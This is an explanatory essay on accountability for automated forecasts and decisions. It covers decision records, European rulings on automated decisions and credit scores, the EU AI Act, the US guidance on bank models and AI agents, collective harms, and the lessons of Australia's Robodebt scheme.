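A family may dispute an insurer's denial a year after the forecast, by which time engineers have replaced the model several times and the physician has left. The court then has to rely on what the insurer recorded at the time.

### What a decision record has to contain

To reconstruct an action, an outsider needs the data the software used, the software version, the forecast and its uncertainty, the threshold, the owner, any override and the reason for it, and the outcome. In the example below, an insurer's software forecasts that a woman recovering from a broken hip probably no longer needs nursing care, and her physician disagrees.

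| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Patient 20417, day 19 of her stay, 9 March, 6:02 a.m. |
| Data | Therapist's assessment of 6 March; nursing notes up to 8 March; no information about stairs at home |
| Version | Version 4.2, released 1 March, with the language model's summary of the notes saved in full |
| Forecast | 7% chance that she still needs nursing care (plausible range 3–15%) |
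| Threshold | Below 10%, a physician reviews the case; set by the chief medical officer on 12 January, with her calculation attached |
| Owner of the action | Dr Ruth Adler, reviewing physician; 22 minutes spent |
| Override and reason | Payment continued for seven days, because the nursing home said by phone that she could not climb the stairs to her flat |
| Outcome | Therapist cleared her to go home on day 26 |

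The record shows that the physician had time to examine the case and had information the software lacked. Without the range, 7% would look safely below the threshold, but the range extends to 15%, so the case was close. The head of patient records could have the missing information about stairs recorded for every patient. The insurer can add the outcome to its calibration check.

The threshold entry includes the chief medical officer's calculation because the number alone wouldn't show why she chose it. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat choosing a threshold as an accountability decision as well as an engineering one, and want organisations to record the reasons. They also report that organisations using language models routinely lack a named person who answers for the system, a traceable record of how it produced an output, and a defined way to correct mistakes.

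The software should write most of the record when it acts, and the insurer should store that record where the people who run the software can't edit it. If staff fill in the reasons after a complaint arrives, they may give reasons they didn't have at the time. A language model can summarise the same notes differently the next time, so the insurer has to save the summary itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, is interested in similar records for AI agents. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* suggests that banks preserve the inputs, sources, approvals, overrides, system changes and calls to other software behind each important action.

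Forecast records are cheap to store. At 20 kilobytes a record, the kettle chain's 4,000 forecasts a day would take up about 29 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Medical records cost more to keep because the insurer has to protect them. European law also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The insurer should keep each record at least until the patient can no longer appeal.

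An institution can test its records by giving twenty old ones to someone from another department. If that person can't explain an action without asking the engineers, the record is incomplete.

### Whether software is easier to examine than a person

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can be easier to examine than a person. An examiner can rerun the software on a woman's loan application with only her sex changed, but nobody can find out what a loan officer would have decided if the applicant had been a man, and the officer may not know either.

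Researchers can also test people's decisions for discrimination, but this takes far more work than testing software. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. Those with typically white names got about 50% more calls from employers than similar CVs with typically Black names. The experiment measured an average across employers, so it couldn't show whether a particular recruiter had discriminated. An examiner with access to one company's hiring software could run 5,000 comparisons in minutes.

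In a 2019 study, researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer were able to find racial bias in software used by hospitals because they had its scores, its inputs and the patients' later health records. The software forecast patients' medical costs, and hospitals used the forecasts to decide who should get extra help. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

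Outsiders often don't get that access. In the nH Predict case, the court did not make UnitedHealth hand over the code or data, and the code would not have explained the managers' 1% target anyway. A language model may also give reasons that don't match how it reached its answer. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly make their own argument conditional on the law requiring firms to keep the data and records. Software is probably easier to examine than a person when there is a good record and permission to rerun the model, but otherwise it may be harder, since a court can at least question a loan officer.

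### The European right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This can include refusing someone a loan or stopping a benefit. The right doesn't cover an automated order for goods such as kettles, because that isn't a decision about a person.

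An institution may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An employee's signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22, because guidelines from European data-protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result.

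#### When a score is itself the decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would have no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. A company that sells forecasts about people can therefore be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR even if its customer takes the last step.

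The judgment doesn't define how much reliance is enough. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. A bank whose decisions usually match the scores could have loan officers decide a sample of applications before seeing the scores, to try to show that it judges applicants independently.

#### What counts as an explanation

The right to an explanation comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court explained what this means in case C-203/22 in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

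The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, how it had actually used the customer's data to reach the result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

Suppose the phone company refuses anyone whose forecast chance of missing payments is 10% or more, and a customer's forecast is 14%. The company could tell her that it would have been 9% if she had lived at her address for two years instead of four months. She could then check whether four months is correct, or argue that the rule is unfair to people who have just moved. But the company has picked one of many changes that would have led to a different decision, and she would still need the calibration results to judge whether its forecasts are accurate.

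A company that wants to withhold information from a customer as a trade secret must give that information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### How Europe and Britain are changing these rights

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would list the conditions under which institutions may automate decisions, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them. At present, a borrower can argue that a lender doesn't need to automate a decision about a contract because an employee could make it. The proposal would rule out that argument. It is separate from the bill that postponed parts of the EU's AI Act, and it takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

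Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that have applied since February 2026. Institutions may now automate most significant decisions, although tight restrictions remain on those that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that phrase covers.

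The British approach suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a refused phone contract, where a quick appeal may be all the customer needs. The approach protects people less when the harm happens before they can appeal, or when they are too ill to do so.

### Duties that don't depend on a complaint

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on institutions even if nobody complains. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or decide who gets public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems to record events automatically and to let a person understand, override and stop them. The Act names automation bias as something the overseer has to watch for.

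An organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system's performance and suspend it if it poses a serious risk. For many high-risk systems, someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it extends to cases that Article 22 does not cover.

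The user must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for many disputes. Frances Walter, for example, waited more than a year for a ruling on her nursing care. The logs also needn't contain everything in the insurer's record. They could show that a physician opened the file and clicked "continue", but not the physician's reason for doing so.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses of the kinds listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the original date of 2 August 2026. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. This exemption gives companies a reason to keep using ageing models.

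Simple forecasts may fall outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as AI exclude basic statistical predictors, such as one that estimates how many of a product a shop will sell each day.

#### American federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on how US federal agencies should manage high-impact AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions, because a forecast can be a principal basis for a decision that an official signs.

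The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply. For each high-impact use, they must test the system before launch, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, and give affected people a way to seek human review or appeal where appropriate. An agency must stop using any system that doesn't meet these standards. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the memorandum gives individuals no right to sue if the agency doesn't comply.

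The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22 for private companies, but some older laws help. For example, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision.

### Bank guidance that leaves out AI agents

For fifteen years, American banks followed SR 11-7, regulators' guidance on models. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2 in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its output with actual outcomes, keeping an inventory of models, and specifying who is responsible at each stage. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed.

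The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners won't criticise a bank just for not following it, but regulators can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve also said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technology may need a different approach.

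Suppose a bank's statistical model forecasts a 40% chance that a payment is fraudulent. A fixed rule holds any payment above 30%, and an AI agent reads the customer's messages and decides whether to release it. SR 26-2 covers the forecast. It probably doesn't cover the rule by itself, because its definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It does, however, count losses from decisions based on a model's output. It excludes the agent, which makes the final decision on the payment.

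#### The argument over the exclusion

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old guidance, SR 11-7, fitted language models badly but objects that regulators removed it without a replacement. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and the new guidance doesn't specify who is accountable for the result. The article asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each of its agents "without making a phone call first".

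American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues the opposite, that general risk-management expectations still apply, as do the laws on what banks do with AI's output. SR 26-2 supports this view, since it tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for excluded systems. Each bank therefore decides what is adequate, and a bank under pressure to automate may choose controls that are too weak.

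The regulators promised in April to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and no joint request seems to have appeared by the end of November. The FDIC published its own request for comment on how it examines banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC mentions agentic AI in the request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe uses of technology from controlled experiments.

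In June, examiners were asking during routine inspections whether banks had stop switches and human oversight for their AI, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October, regulators were also asking whether banks could track and audit an agent's decisions. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

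#### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess the systems that SR 26-2 had excluded, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework ranks uses of AI by what could go wrong and how freely the system acts, not by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four levels of risk, of which the highest covers systems that act with significant autonomy and can affect customers or finances.

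Parts of the OCC's supervisory framework for AI closely match the safeguards a forecasting pipeline needs, including the conditions for effective human review that the National Law Review describes. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner and permissions. It also quotes the OCC's view that an agent's action outside its approved purpose may be a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with its prompts or its supplier's updates.

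But the framework creates no new requirements and mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. It also applies only to banks the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and their umbrella group published its own questions for examiners in September.

Regulators are loosening other guidance as well. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal to replace the 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, which matters for banks that buy forecasts from them. Failing to follow the new version would not by itself lead to supervisory action either. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to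 criticise banks. She is concerned that examiners won't keep up with the risks from AI. A framework that helps examiners find a badly controlled agent is less useful if they can't do much about it.

### Forecasts that single out no one

The rights in Article 22 of the GDPR belong to individuals. Suppose a hospital group's software forecasts low demand in one town and closes the maternity ward there at weekends. A woman who has to travel an extra hour to give birth has a grievance, but she can't demand an explanation under the GDPR, because the software made no decision about her and may have used no personal data. If the hospital is public and she can find out that a forecast led to the closure, she might be able to challenge it under laws on public consultation or health care.

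The same division applies to police forecasts. The AI Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban generally doesn't cover software that forecasts where crime will happen, even though extra patrols affect everyone who lives there. If a feedback loop in the forecasts sends officers to the wrong neighbourhood, residents can't appeal, because none of them has received a decision.

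Losses can also spread across a whole market. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that traders' reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like behaviour, and that AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up a run on a bank, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. An agent that moves one customer's savings to a safer bank helps that customer, but when thousands of agents do it in the same hour, they harm the remaining depositors at the bank they leave, who have no one to appeal to. Rules that halt trading limit some of the damage, but they don't provide an explanation to the people who lose money.

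Rostami-Tabar and colleagues also ask whether a badly designed forecast wrongs people by exposing them to risk, even if nothing goes wrong. A river authority with a broken flood model may be lucky for ten years. Residents would have suffered no loss they could take to court, but they would want someone to find the fault before a flood causes harm.

An institution that uses forecasts of this kind has to set up its own forum for questioning the people responsible. The hospital group could publish the record behind each ward closure, including the forecast, the threshold and the name of whoever is responsible for the threshold, and have an auditor or a council committee question that person every year. If the record covers only numbers of births, it contains no patient's data, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold it. Publication and questioning would still depend on the group's goodwill unless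 a law or a regulator required them.

### What late redress cost in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people can appeal but their appeals don't change the rule behind the decisions. The scheme estimated past income rather than forecasting, but it had the main parts of an automated pipeline. Software turned data into an estimate, and a rule turned the estimate into a demand for money.

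Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. From 2015, the government compared these reports with a fortnightly average, calculated by dividing the annual income in tax office records by 26. If the average was higher than the reported income and the person couldn't show why, the government raised a debt against them. The scheme relied heavily on automation from 2016, and the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

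Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would average her annual income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate that she had been overpaid A$200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. She would get a demand for A$2,600 that she didn't owe, and might have to find years-old payslips to disprove it.

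| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging in this way lacks a legal basis |
| 2015 | The scheme begins |
| March 2017 | A member of the appeals tribunal rules that averaging alone can't prove a debt |
| November 2019 | The government concedes in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid, and stops relying on averaging alone |
| May 2020 | The government announces repayments |
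| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a settlement with A$112 million in compensation |
| July 2023 | A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, publishes its report |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval |

In its 2021 judgment, the court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Repaying the money did not undo the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

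The tribunal's early rulings could have ended the scheme, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the government didn't change its method. The government also didn't appeal against the rulings, which would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme. Each person who won at the tribunal had only their own debt cancelled, while the software sent out thousands more.

Later reforms and investigations addressed parts of this. In September 2024, a public service inquiry found that twelve current and former officials, including two department heads, had broken the code of conduct, though it could not penalise those who had left. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the previous tribunal the following month. In February 2025, the national anti-corruption commission agreed to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, after first declining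 to. From 10 December 2026, privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer using personal information. The Royal Commission had asked for more, including plain-language explanations, access for outside experts to the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions.

Robodebt only partly supports the case for detailed records. A record of each debt would have shown an outsider that the "fortnightly income" was an annual figure divided by 26. But officials already knew that, and some had legal advice against the practice. They needed a superior, a minister or a court to make them act on that advice.

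### Appeals that correct the rule

One successful appeal is weak evidence of how often software is wrong, as the figures in the nH Predict case illustrate. The reasons for the ruling can be much more informative. If a tribunal finds that dividing annual income by 26 can't prove a debt, every debt that rests only on that calculation is in doubt.

Suppose a benefits agency stops 1,000 payments a month because of a fraud forecast, and 50 of these decisions are wrong. Thirty of the 50 happen because the software counts a single redundancy payment as a monthly wage. If a fifth of the 50 families appeal and all of them win, the agency corrects ten mistakes. If it also searches its records for the wage fault once a ruling identifies it, it can correct all 30 of those cases and about four of the other 20 through appeals, for a total of 34. The agency can do this search only if its records include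 the data and software version behind each decision.

The ownership table should therefore require someone to read every appeal decision that goes against the agency and send the reasons to the owner of the model or threshold at fault. The owner should have a deadline for either changing the rule or explaining to the committee why it should stay. If the reasons suggest that the rule is unlawful, the agency should stop acting on it until that question is answered.

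A family may also need the payment to continue while it appeals. The agency could object that people would then appeal just to delay the cut. In the worst case, all 1,000 families appeal. If each review takes two weeks and two weeks of benefits cost $200, the agency pays $190,000 to the 950 families who weren't entitled to it. Continuing payment is still worthwhile if a two-week gap would do an average of more than $3,800 of harm to each of the 50 families wrongly cut off. A missed rent payment might not cost a family that much, but an eviction could. If only half of the other 950 families appeal, the break-even harm per family falls to $1,900.
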